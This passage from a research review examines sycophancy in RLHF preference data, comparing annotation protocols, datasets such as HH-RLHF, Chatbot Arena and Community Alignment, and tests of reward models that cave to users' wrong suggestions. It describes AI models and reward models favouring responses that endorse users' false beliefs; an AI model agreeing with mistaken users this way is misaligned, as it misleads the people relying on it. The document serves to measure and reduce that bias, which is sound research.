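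Because of this combination, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that author-coupled labelling produces more sycophantic reward models and policies. This depends on self-agreement contributing much to the bias, because independent raters can also favour the user's opinion.

The table illustrates the possible effect of changing who labels. Suppose 30% of an independent rater pool accepts the false claim. For mistaken users, the share of labels favouring the endorsing response falls from 70% with author-raters to 49% with independent ones (0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 40). In log-odds, it falls from +0.85 to −0.04. Shapira and colleagues prove that, when the Bradley-Terry model fits raters' choices, the average log-odds on mixed pairs has the same sign as the reward gap. In this example, changing who labels would therefore turn a clear reward for agreement into a very slight penalty. The benefit depends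 on how rare the mistaken belief is among raters. If 80% of the pool held it, the share would fall by only 6 points instead of 21.

Independent raters also make more mistakes when the user rejects the false claim. The error rate for these users rises from 25% with author-raters to 34% with independent raters, because some of the new raters believe the myth. If 30% of users also believe it, the overall error rate is 38.5% under both protocols, because independent labelling has only moved errors from users who believe the claim to users who reject it. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would see no benefit, even though the difference in labels between the two groups of users had shrunk from 45 points to 15.

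There appears to be no published test of the conjecture. In their own experiments, Shapira and colleagues scored model-written responses with existing reward models and collected no new labels. Sharma and colleagues used independent raters but had no author-raters to compare them with. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared three preference datasets and attributed some of the differences between them to annotation protocol. But the datasets also contain different kinds of claims and users, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of authorship.

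One of those datasets, Community Alignment, could support a better test. Introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), it contains prompts that annotators wrote themselves and 2,582 prompts that at least ten annotators judged. Comparing the two sets directly would confound authorship with subject matter, since people choose their own topics. A cleaner test would have new raters relabel the original responses to the author-written prompts, so that their labels and the author's concern the same text, and then look at mixed pairs where the author was wrong.

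A new rater's label may be no better than the author's when the two differ. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared outsiders' labels for the emotions in people's posts with the writers' own labels. Agreement ranged from 0 to 0.45 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An outsider can look up whether antibiotics cure colds, but may misjudge what a worried person was asking for. A relabelling test should therefore use claims with known answers.

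### What researchers have measured on human raters

No published experiment with human raters appears to compare annotation protocols on the agreement shift either. The closest experiments with people vary the assistant's behaviour rather than the user's opinion. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones, both in hypothetical scenarios and in live conversations. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) randomly assigned participants to assistants with different levels of sycophancy. This design shows how people react to agreement, but in a live conversation the rater is also the user, so user-agreement and self-agreement again can't be distinguished.

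Ghafouri and colleagues studied a related problem, annotators who contradict themselves. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, with the prompts grouped into themes such as privacy or self-harm. For each annotator, the researchers divided the variance of the ratings within a theme by the variance expected from random groups of that person's ratings, and treated a high ratio as a sign of inconsistency. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. The researchers report that removing the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts.

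This matters for preference labels because it suggests that unstable judgments may lean in one direction, in which case collecting more of them won't cancel the error. But the 18.6% figure needs caution, because Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain how it relates to the counts in their appendix. There they simulate panels of five and find 17 prompts whose majority flips when only the consistent half votes, and 11 when only the inconsistent half does. The ratio is also a doubtful measure of inconsistency. Prompts within a theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so an annotator who carefully separates mild privacy questions from serious ones will have a higher ratio than someone who rates every privacy question 70. Removing people with high ratios might therefore remove some of the most discerning annotators.

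The study doesn't measure agreement bias either. Its annotators rated prompts rather than choosing between responses, and no two prompts differed only in the user's opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether filtering annotators this way improves a reward model.

### A proposal to audit raters' states

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* hypothesizes that raters' judgment changes as they work, with sustained stress making them prefer responses that validate feelings immediately and without conditions. If a share f of labels comes from stressed raters, and stress raises the probability of choosing such a response by δ, the average probability rises by f · δ. With illustrative values of 20% for f and 15 points for δ, the rise is 3 points. Adding more raters under the same conditions would not remove this rise. Nobody has measured f or δ in preference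 labelling.

Most of the proposal is untested. The evidence that annotation work causes psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, and it doesn't show that strained raters choose different responses. Only one of the proposal's five predictions directly concerns raters, whose preference for unconditional validation should grow with cumulative exposure to the content. Testing this requires rater records that companies keep private. The other four predictions concern the outputs of trained models. A planned pilot would examine three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an openly available model, to check whether the proposed measures of emotional style are reliable. It would involve no preference raters, and GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for the new comparisons used in that model's training.

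An opinion experiment could test part of the idea with little extra work by randomising the order of items and recording how long each rater had been working. If tired or distressed raters defer more to the user, the agreement shift should grow during a session. If they instead prefer warmer responses, they will choose the warmer one more often in every version, and the shift should stay roughly the same.

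### When the shift misleads

Very poor labels can still produce a small shift. The shift is zero for a rater who always follows her own mistaken belief, and zero on average for one who clicks at random. A protocol that bores raters into clicking at random could therefore appear to eliminate user-agreement, so researchers need to report accuracy on items with known answers alongside the shift. Repeating items won't identify the rater with the mistaken belief, because her answers are consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a similar gap in consistency checks, which an annotator will pass if she always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", even if the developer meant something else.

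A large shift can also come from good judgment. If a user says she already knows that antibiotics don't work on colds, a rater might reasonably prefer a shorter answer about rest and fluids to one that also corrects the myth. A stated opinion can also be evidence, as when a user who has read the label on her medicine says it contains an antibiotic. When the question is which of two poems suits a user's wedding, her opinion should largely decide the label.

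Experimenters can reduce this problem by choosing factual claims on which the user has no special knowledge and writing responses that are equally useful whatever she believes. They can then ask a separate group of experts which response is better in each version. If the experts choose the same response each time but the raters' choices change with the user's stated opinion, the change probably doesn't reflect good judgment.

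## Agreement in existing preference datasets

Researchers can cheaply look for agreement bias in the several hundred thousand preference labels that developers have already published, whereas experiments on human raters require paying for new labels. The usual method is to have a language model score how much each response agrees with the user, then count how often raters chose the response that agrees more.

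The result is only a correlation, because nobody changed the users' opinions or assigned raters to protocols. Raters may have chosen responses that agreed with users because the users were right, or because those responses were also clearer or better informed.

### A regression on Anthropic's data

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or more concise. A feature scored +1 if response A had more of it, −1 if response B did, and 0 if they were equal. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to the raters' choices:

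P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … )

Each φ is a feature's score, and each α is that feature's regression weight. The formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a weighted sum of features in place of the difference in reward.

The regression predicted the rater's choice 71.3% of the time on held-out pairs. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, was right about 72% of the time, so the features captured nearly as much as a large model could learn. Any single feature moved the predicted preference by at most about six points, from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors. It stayed near the top when the researchers dropped part of the data or removed other features, although sounding authoritative was sometimes a stronger predictor. Truthfulness also made raters more likely to choose a response.

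In a mixed pair where the user is wrong, the agreeing response scores +1 for matching the user's beliefs and −1 for truthfulness. With everything else equal, the regression predicts that raters will choose it only if belief-matching has a larger weight than truthfulness. But the regression uses the same belief-matching weight whether the user is right or wrong, so it can't show whether raters reward agreement less when the user is wrong.

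The feature is also broader than agreement bias, because GPT-4 judged which response better matched the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". That includes responses that are simply helpful, such as a vegetarian recipe for a user who asked for one. GPT-4's mistakes about truth could inflate the feature's weight further. If users are usually right and GPT-4 sometimes fails to notice which response is accurate, the weight on matching beliefs will include some of the effect of truthfulness.

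### A grader that judges the claim first

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta applied their scheme for judging the user's claim before the response to three datasets. Their grader is a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview in the main analysis. It assesses whether each claim is valid, how open the user seems to disagreement, and how much harm a wrong answer could do. It then rates the response on a seven-point scale from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). Fixed rules combine the validity of the claim with the type of response to determine whether the agreement was inappropriate.

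For the antibiotics question, the grader should mark the user's claim as invalid and the suggestion of a five-day course as implicit validation, so that response should receive a flag.

The researchers checked these flags against human judgment. Three of them labelled 299 responses, and the grader matched the majority on 92%. It caught all 131 responses that the majority considered inappropriate agreement, but it also flagged 24 that the majority accepted. On 99 other examples labelled by five experts, its accuracy was 92.9%. Both sets of human labels were settled after discussion, so they probably contain less disagreement than independent labels would.

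The evidence for the seven-step scale is weaker, and the main comparison between datasets depends on that scale. Three language models graded the same 14,201 pairs, judging which response was more validating or whether the two were tied. Any two models agreed on only 54% to 61% of pairs, with Cohen's kappa between 0.29 and 0.41. Random grading errors would tend to hide a real preference for agreement, but errors that favour a particular style of response could create the appearance of a preference that doesn't exist.

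### The three datasets

Bhattacharjee and colleagues sampled up to 50,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. For each pair, they recorded whether the response the rater chose was more agreeing than the other, equally agreeing or less agreeing. Their margin is the percentage of pairs in which the chosen response was more agreeing minus the percentage in which it was less agreeing. The final column below is calculated from their figures and excludes ties.

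| Dataset | Pairs | Chosen response agreed more | Equally | Less | Margin | More agreeing response chosen, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 18,060 | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 12,759 | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 32,891 | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% | 52% |

Without ties, HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena are indistinguishable. Ties also account for more than half of the nine-point difference between HH-RLHF and Community Alignment. If HH-RLHF had as many ties as Community Alignment, and raters still chose the more agreeing response in 59% of the untied pairs, its margin would be about 5%. Ties depend mainly on the responses and the grader rather than on what raters prefer.

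The answer format also affects the number of ties. Raters in Community Alignment chose one response out of four, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues turned each choice into three pairs by matching the chosen response with each rejected one. Suppose one response agrees with the user, three correct him, and raters are 1.5 times as likely to choose the agreeing response as any one of the corrections. In 100 choices, they pick the agreeing response about 33 times, which produces 100 pairs where the chosen response agrees more. The other 67 choices produce 67 pairs where the chosen response agrees less and 133 ties. The margin is 11% of all pairs, whereas a direct choice between the agreeing response and one correction would have given 20%. With ties excluded, the chosen response agrees more in 60% of pairs in both formats, so this share is a fairer basis for comparison if raters choose this way.

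That share depends on the grader. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader, raters chose the more agreeing response in 56% of untied pairs in Community Alignment, compared with 59% in HH-RLHF and 60% in Chatbot Arena. The graders didn't all cover the same pairs, so some of the change between graders may come from the sample. With every grader, the margin was positive in every dataset and smallest in Community Alignment, but how much smaller is uncertain.

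The margin counts all agreement, including agreement with users who are right. The flags for inappropriate agreement are closer to a measure of sycophancy, and they show much smaller differences. In HH-RLHF, only the chosen response was flagged in 8.8% of pairs, and only the rejected response was flagged in 6.4%. The figures were 10.9% and 8.8% in Chatbot Arena, and 6.6% and 6.5% in Community Alignment.

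Raters also disliked responses that challenged a valid claim. In Chatbot Arena, when only one of the two responses did this, voters chose it about 26% of the time. When only one response agreed inappropriately, they chose it about 55% of the time. So part of the apparent preference for agreement is a reasonable dislike of unjustified criticism.

Even a clear preference in the labels wouldn't show how much sycophancy a model learns from them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these human labels. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that most of the sycophancy in three open model families was present before preference training.

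### Valid and invalid claims

Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that raters' preference for validation is concentrated where agreement is appropriate. They support this by calculating the margin separately for different kinds of claims:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
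| Contested, factual | +9.8% | +7.8% | +1.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1% | +12.1% | −3.2% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

HH-RLHF fits the argument fairly well, because the margin is large for valid claims and small for invalid moral ones. Chatbot Arena doesn't fit, because its largest margin in the table is for invalid moral claims, where voters had the least reason to reward agreement. For example, a user might plan to post fake reviews of a bad landlord and want to hear that the landlord deserves it.

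These slices are imprecise. The average conversation contains more than two claims, and the grader labels the whole conversation with the validity of its least valid claim. A conversation with a false factual claim and a reasonable moral one can therefore appear under "invalid, moral". Some slices may also be small, because the results include any slice with more than 100 comparisons. If a slice had 100 comparisons and half were ties, its margin would be uncertain by about 14 points in either direction. With an error that large, Chatbot Arena's +23.4% would still be positive, but Community Alignment's −2.3% could easily be zero or slightly positive.

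The margin also varied with how open to disagreement users seemed. In Chatbot Arena, it was +21.8% for valid claims when users seemed closed to disagreement and +13.4% when they seemed open to it. When users were wrong but seemed open, the margin was −3.5%. Since the voters are also the users, this may mean only that people choose the kind of response they wanted, whether criticism or reassurance.

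### Advice without an answer key

Many questions to chatbots contain no claim that a grader could check. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied requests for personal advice, and defined sycophancy there as protecting the user's self-image too much. Its measures include whether a response offers emotional validation, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing of the problem. *Social Sycophancy* concluded that preference datasets reward such behaviour. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the final version of this work found that preferred responses in four datasets had slightly but significantly higher rates of this behaviour than rejected ones.

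The difference between how often chosen and rejected responses accept the user's framing can be small even if raters care a lot about it. Across the eight models that Cheng and colleagues tested, 90% of responses to open-ended advice questions accepted the user's framing, compared with 60% of human answers. If each response in a pair independently has a 90% chance of accepting it, the two differ in only 18% of pairs. Raters who always chose the accepting response in those pairs would produce a difference of 18 percentage points. If they chose it 60% of the time, the difference would be less than four points.

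These measures are also less direct measures of accuracy than the Meta grader, because when someone's friend hasn't replied to a text, a response can comfort that person without misleading them.

### How much of the contrast comes from protocol

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the contrast between the datasets is partly due to annotation protocol. They think Chatbot Arena's voters may choose what they personally like, while Community Alignment's raters may think more explicitly about values. They recommend using representative groups of raters and more diverse responses, which might capture preferences against unwarranted validation. This recommendation assumes that the protocol caused the contrast, but the datasets differ in many other ways.

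Such a comparison can mislead when the datasets contain different mixes of conversations. Suppose raters in two datasets behave identically, with a margin of +15% on factual claims and −5% on claims that users make about themselves. If 90% of the conversations in one dataset are about facts and the rest are about users, its overall margin is +13%. If the split in the other is 40% and 60%, its overall margin is +3%. The protocols appear to differ by ten percentage points although they had no effect.

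The real datasets differ in their mix of conversations. Among the conversations that Bhattacharjee and colleagues kept, 92% in HH-RLHF and 86% in Chatbot Arena contained factual claims, compared with 59% in Community Alignment. Claims about the user's own character or abilities appeared in 37% of Community Alignment conversations, but in only 13% and 10% of those in the other two datasets. Chatbot Arena had the most users who seemed closed to disagreement.

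Who wrote the prompts may explain less about agreement in these datasets than it first appears to. In Chatbot Arena, raters judge replies to prompts they wrote. In Community Alignment, raters wrote some of the opening prompts and every later message, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe HH-RLHF raters as choosing the more helpful response as if they had written the request, but if the labels came from the early Anthropic interface that Lambert describes, the raters had in fact written it. In that case, all three datasets would consist largely of people judging replies to their own messages.

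The same paper describes the rater's task in Community Alignment simply as choosing a preferred response from four candidates, which is close to the voter's task in Chatbot Arena. The emphasis on values came from the responses, because the researchers prompted a model to write several answers representing diverse values. For the opening turn, they added a fourth, ordinary answer. In Chatbot Arena, the two responses usually come from different models. If the stronger model also tends to be more agreeable, its wins will look like a preference for agreement.

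The choice of candidate responses can have a large effect on what models learn from a preference dataset. In a Community Alignment experiment that changed only the candidate responses, the same AI judge picked those that fitted a particular set of values, such as religious and traditional ones. Models fine-tuned on independently sampled responses barely moved toward the chosen values, even when the responses came from 21 different models. When a single model had written deliberately varied responses, the fine-tuned models beat the original models in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. The experiment didn't measure agreement with users.

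The datasets also differ in their raters. Community Alignment's 3,603 raters, in five countries, earned between $28 and $90 an hour, received training and took attention tests. HH-RLHF's 169,352 comparisons came from 115 raters, according to the Community Alignment paper, so the habits of a few dozen people could shape that dataset.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran two checks that remove some of these differences. The first limited Community Alignment to English. The overall margin stayed close to zero, at +0.7%, so language doesn't explain the contrast. The second limited it to raters in the United States. Leaving out ties, these raters chose the more agreeing response 59% of the time when the user made a valid factual claim, and 60% of the time when the conversation included an invalid one. Both figures match the overall results for HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. But on contested claims that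 users made about themselves, the same raters preferred less agreement, with a margin of −14.2%.

These subsets are small. The figure for invalid factual claims comes from 125 choices, expanded into 375 pairs. Still, the results suggest that Community Alignment's low overall margin depends heavily on what its users talked about. They provide little evidence that its protocol made raters better at rejecting responses that agree with false claims.

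### Getting closer to a protocol effect

Matching is the easier way to improve the comparison. Researchers could limit all three datasets to English conversations that contain one factual claim, then compare conversations whose claims are equally valid and whose users seem equally open to disagreement. They could also drop ties and choose pairs whose responses are similar in length.

Matching responses by model is harder because Chatbot Arena usually pairs different models. But researchers can estimate how often one model beats another across all their contests, then check whether it wins more often than that when its response agrees more than the other model's. This would separate a preference for agreement from a preference for the stronger model, but it would not account for differences between raters.

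A stronger design would collect new labels on the same pairs under two protocols. Researchers could take pairs from both Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment and randomly assign each rater to one protocol. For example, they could ask one group only for a preference and ask the other to consider how each response treats the user's values. Suppose raters chose the response that agrees more with the user in 59% of Chatbot Arena pairs under the first protocol and 58% under the second, and in 53% and 52% of Community Alignment pairs. The protocol would then account for a difference of one percentage point, and the prompts and responses for a difference of six.

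A study would need about 790 independent labels on untied pairs under each protocol to detect an effect as large as the observed difference between 59% and 52%. The new raters would not have written the prompts, so the study could test the effects of instructions, pay or answer format, but not the effect of having raters judge responses to their own prompts.

Unlike most preference datasets, Community Alignment also includes raters' written explanations of their choices, for 44% of comparisons. Researchers could take pairs in which the user was wrong and see whether raters who chose the response that agreed with the user mention its accuracy, its tone or the user's feelings. Praise for the accuracy of a false answer would suggest self-agreement, and a complaint that the correction sounded harsh would suggest user-agreement. People don't always know or admit why they prefer something, so these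 explanations would be more useful for choosing which protocol to test than for measuring its effect.

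## Testing the reward model trained on each label set

Better labels can make a policy more accurate only if the reward model trained on them scores responses differently. Most of the measurements below come from existing reward models, so they show how common the bias is but not which protocol increased or reduced it.

### Two label sets and one training recipe

Suppose a developer wants to know whether search tools for raters are worth paying for. She takes 20,000 response pairs, including many mixed pairs, and randomly assigns raters to two groups. Both groups label every pair the same number of times, but only one group can use the tools. She then trains the same base model on each label set, with the same settings and example order, so the two reward models differ only in the labels they were trained on.

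The base model has to stay fixed because it has a large effect on the results. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of open reward models that share a training pipeline but start from different base models. When a user suggested a wrong answer, these models switched to it on 24% to 43% of the questions they had answered correctly without the suggestion. A 19-point difference between models could easily hide a five-point effect of the protocol.

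Training is also partly random, so the developer should repeat it with several random seeds for each label set. If test results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of two points, and she trains five reward models per label set, a difference of less than about three points between the label sets' average results could easily be due to chance.

Training with different seeds doesn't show how much the results depend on which raters were recruited, because two groups following the same protocol would still produce somewhat different labels. The developer can estimate this variation by collecting a second set of labels from new raters under the ordinary protocol and training a reward model on it. If the reward models trained on the two ordinary label sets differ by four points, a four-point advantage for search isn't convincing.

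Both reward models also need the same answer key. Developers often check a reward model against labels held back from training. If the raters favoured agreement, the held-back labels will favour it too, and a reward model that has learned the bias will score well. The test should use claims that don't appear in the training pairs. Otherwise, a good result might only mean that the reward model has learned the facts about antibiotics and colds. As when testing human raters, the test should include some users who are right.

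Comparing reward models trained on equal numbers of labels collected with and without search shows whether search improves each label. But if a label with search takes three times as long to collect, the developer should also compare a model trained on 20,000 labels with search to one trained on 60,000 without it, because she could collect either set on the same budget.

### Measuring the reward gap

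The reward gap is hard to compare between reward models because each has its own scale. On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, Fein and colleagues found that one model scored preferred responses an average of 2.8 points higher than rejected ones, while another scored them 10.7 points higher. The scale can differ even between reward models trained from the same base model. More consistent labels produce larger score differences, because the Bradley-Terry formula assigns a nearly unanimous choice a large difference in score.

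Suppose a new protocol raises the gap from 0.5 to 0.6 but doubles the standard deviation of scores within a prompt from 1 to 2. The gap divided by the standard deviation then falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Researchers should report both the raw gap and this ratio. The ratio is easier to compare, but policy training responds to the raw gap unless the developer rescales the rewards.

The share of prompts with a positive gap avoids this problem because it depends only on which group of responses scores higher. However, it counts a gap of 0.01 as much as a gap of 3, so a protocol that halved every gap would leave the share unchanged.

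Shapira and colleagues measured this share for three open reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. They used factual questions that Sharma and colleagues had adapted to include pressure from the user. In some prompts, the user tentatively suggests an answer, and in others the user challenges the assistant's earlier answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 responses that support the user's stance and 64 that put accuracy first. For example, when a user thinks muscle can turn into fat without exercise, the agreeing response confirms this and the correcting response explains that it can't.

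On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the reward models gave a higher average score to responses that agreed with a mistaken user than to responses that corrected the user. The share was similar for all three models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

That estimate depends on the style of the responses. Instructing a model to support the user may make it sound warmer and more confident, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for length or sentiment. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers, reward models chose those answers over incorrect ones about 23 points less often on average. A reward model could therefore prefer a confident endorsement to a correction because the correction is worded cautiously.

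Length can bias the reward gap in either direction. Fein and colleagues found that an older reward model, built on the language model DeBERTa, scored the correct answer to a maths problem above an incorrect one 50% of the time when the correct answer was concise and 84% when it was wordy. A newer model from the Allen Institute for AI showed the opposite pattern, with 81% for concise answers and 56% for wordy ones. If corrections are longer than endorsements, the first model will understate the reward gap and the second will overstate it.

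The choice of prompts may also have affected the estimate. Shapira and colleagues describe their prompts as containing misconceptions, but one example asks for the assistant's favourite colour, which has no factual answer, and one template has the user suggest the correct answer. That template accounts for 1,817 of the 8,339 prompts listed. It may be on the list by mistake, but if the researchers did count its prompts, and half of them had a positive gap, an overall share of 35% would imply about 31% for the rest.

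Differences in style between responses matter less in a protocol comparison because both reward models score the same responses. They can still skew the comparison if raters with search tools come to prefer longer answers, so the test should include short corrections and long, detailed endorsements.

The quality of the correction also matters when testing a reward model for sycophancy, because the model might give a brief correction a low score simply for its lack of detail. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues used their set of misconceptions to test the reward model behind Claude 2. It scored the sycophantic response higher than a brief truthful one for 95% of the misconceptions. When the truthful response also explained the error, the sycophantic response still scored higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. The second result is better evidence of sycophancy, but the two figures cover different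 sets of claims, so the difference between them doesn't measure the benefit of an explanation.

### When the user suggests an answer

Researchers can avoid most problems of style by measuring the agreement shift, and a single reward model can score every version of the prompt. Let E be a response that endorses a claim and C one that corrects it. The reward model's version of the agreement shift is

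[r(E | user affirms) − r(C | user affirms)] − [r(E | user denies) − r(C | user denies)]

Any fixed preference for the length or tone of one response cancels out. For example, a shift of 0.6 could raise the predicted chance that a rater prefers E from 50% to about 65%.

Fein and colleagues used a simpler measure, with multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They found the questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest. They then added a user's suggestion, such as "I think the answer is Paris", and recorded how often the suggested answer scored highest. Each response briefly stated an answer, so the responses differed very little in style.

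The cave rate is the share of these questions on which the reward model switches to a wrong suggestion. The table also shows how often it chose the user's answer when the user was right. The last two columns show d′, the ability to tell right from wrong, and c, the lean toward agreement, calculated from these figures with the earlier formulas.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 accuracy | Suggested answer chosen, user wrong (cave rate) | Suggested answer chosen, user right | d′ | c |
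|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 26.4% | 63.3% | 60.2% | −0.08 | −0.30 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 69.8% | 43.1% | 84.0% | 1.17 | −0.41 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 85.4% | 23.7% | 95.9% | 2.46 | −0.51 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 79.8% | 58.3% | 99.6% | 2.44 | −1.43 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89.4% | 30.8% | 89.3% | 1.74 | −0.37 |

The cave rates alone suggest that DeBERTa and AllenAI-Llama-8B have the same problem, but they fail for different reasons. DeBERTa chose the suggested answer about 60% of the time whether it was right or wrong. Its accuracy on ordinary maths answers was no better than chance, so many of the questions it "answered correctly" were probably lucky guesses. AllenAI-Llama-8B separated right suggestions from wrong ones about as well as Skywork-Qwen-8B, but it had a much stronger lean toward the user. (The values of d′ and c are only rough guides, because the questions had more than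 two options and each reward model had its own set of questions.)

The model with the best RewardBench 2 accuracy didn't have the lowest cave rate. Skywork-Llama-8B scored four points higher than Skywork-Qwen-8B on the benchmark but had a cave rate seven points higher. AllenAI-Llama-8B scored ten points higher than the smallest Skywork model but had a cave rate 15 points higher. A protocol that improves a general benchmark score might therefore do little to reduce sycophancy.

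The mix of questions also affects the results. AllenAI-Llama-8B caved on 27% of questions in PlausibleQA, a set with plausible wrong answers, and on 76% of school maths problems. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the figures were 12% and 51%. Testing one reward model on general knowledge and another on maths could therefore make a good protocol look bad.

Cave rates can also be misleading when researchers compare two label sets, because they include only questions that a reward model answers correctly without a suggestion. A better reward model is therefore scored on more of the hard ones. In an invented example, the ordinary reward model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and caves on 150, a rate of 25%. The reward model trained with search answers the same 600 correctly, plus 100 harder ones. It caves on 120 of the original 600 and 60 of the new 100, so its cave rate is 25.7%, even though it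 caves less often on the questions both models answer correctly.

The new reward model stays correct on 520 questions after a wrong suggestion, compared with 450 for the old one, even though search seems to have made no difference or made things slightly worse. On the 600 questions that both models answered correctly before the suggestion, the cave rate fell from 25% to 20%. Researchers should report the cave rate on these shared questions and each model's total accuracy after the suggestion.

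### Trying to remove agreement from a trained reward model

If developers could easily remove agreement bias from a finished reward model, they would have less reason to pay for better labels. Fein and colleagues tried a method that had worked for simpler biases. A reward model represents each response as a long list of numbers, or vector, just before it calculates the score. The researchers averaged the vectors for responses that agreed with a user's suggestion, subtracted the average for responses that disagreed, and scaled the result to length one. This gives a direction p that points from disagreement toward agreement. For a response with vector h, they removed the part that lies along p:

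h_new = h − (p · h)p

The reward model then calculates its score from h_new. The method worked well for length. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on wordy correct answers rose from 56% to 76%, while its accuracy on concise ones hardly changed.

The results for agreement were mixed. The cave rate fell in 17 of the 20 combinations of reward model and question set, but many of the reductions were small. On school maths, AllenAI-Llama-8B's cave rate rose from 76% to 89%.

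Fein and colleagues also measured a help rate, which is how often a reward model that was wrong on its own switches to the correct answer after the user suggests it. This rate fell in 18 of the 20 combinations, sometimes drastically. On BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, Skywork-Qwen-8B's cave rate fell from 37% to 16%, but its help rate fell from 57% to 17%. The researchers conclude that the direction for agreement overlaps with useful information, so a simple correction of this kind can't remove one without affecting the other.

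Part of that fall is unavoidable, however, because a reward model that ignored users' opinions completely would get no help from users who were right. Whether the loss matters depends on how often users are right when the reward model is wrong, and on how much weight a developer wants to give users' opinions. The result for AllenAI-Llama-8B on maths is harder to justify, because its help rate fell from 96% to 28% and its cave rate also got worse.

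This experiment rules out one easy repair, at least for these five reward models. It doesn't show that better labels would do any better.

### Responses altered in one feature

Another approach keeps the prompt fixed and changes one feature of the response. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used it in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* to test sycophancy, length, list formatting, jargon and vagueness. For sycophancy, they generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. A language model answered each question, rewrote its answer to be more sycophantic, and then rewrote that version to remove the sycophancy. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions because rewriting can change a text in other ways, such as making it smoother. Comparing a rewritten response with the original would mix those changes with the effect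 of sycophancy.

Three crowdworkers judged each pair, and the majority decided the human preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues then calculated two measures:

skew = share of pairs in which the reward model scores the altered response higher

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the reward model and the human majority choose differently

One study tested four reward models trained on an earlier Skywork dataset and three general-purpose language models asked to choose the better response. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, and the reward models chose it at a similar rate. The general-purpose models chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. This difference matters for any protocol that uses language models as raters or lets raters consult them.

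A reward model can have a similar skew to people and still disagree with them about individual responses. The four reward models differed from the human majority on an average of 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs, while a model that picked at random would differ on about 50%. Some of this disagreement comes from the small size of the human panels. If 70% of people prefer one response in every pair, a reward model that always chose that response would still differ from the majority of a three-person panel on about 22% of pairs.

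Comparing the reward model's preferences with those of ordinary raters is useful for finding biases that arise during training. But these raters may themselves favour sycophantic responses, so agreement with them is a poor test of whether a protocol is better. To compare protocols, researchers should use judgements of the altered pairs from experts or from raters with the time and tools to check the claims.

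The alterations also test flattery, which is narrower than agreement with false beliefs. In an example about the benefits of exercise, the sycophantic version congratulates the user on an "insightful question" and praises exercise extravagantly, although the user hasn't claimed anything false. It would be hard to alter a response to the antibiotics question in the same way, because agreeing more with the user's false claim would also make it less accurate. For false claims, changing the user's stated opinion separates agreement from accuracy more cleanly.

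Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models by training them on additional pairs. They took existing pairs in which neither response was sycophantic, rewrote the rejected response to make it sycophantic, and trained the reward model to prefer the original chosen response. Average miscalibration across the five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. For sycophancy, the skew fell, but miscalibration rose from 40.6% to 44.4%.

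The researchers attribute this to overcorrection, because the reward models had already chosen sycophantic responses slightly less often than people did. The rise is only about four pairs in a hundred, so it could be partly noise. Still, a researcher who looked only at the skew would have reported a success. A labelling protocol that tells raters to penalise every sign of agreement could have the same effect, which is another reason to include users who are right and responses whose warmth is appropriate.

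### The Skywork comparison of labelling conditions

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) came closer to comparing protocols in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They trained the Skywork reward models on a large collection of public preference pairs, which human annotators and language models checked and relabelled. To find out which parts of the human work mattered, they had the same annotators label data under three conditions and trained a reward model on each set.

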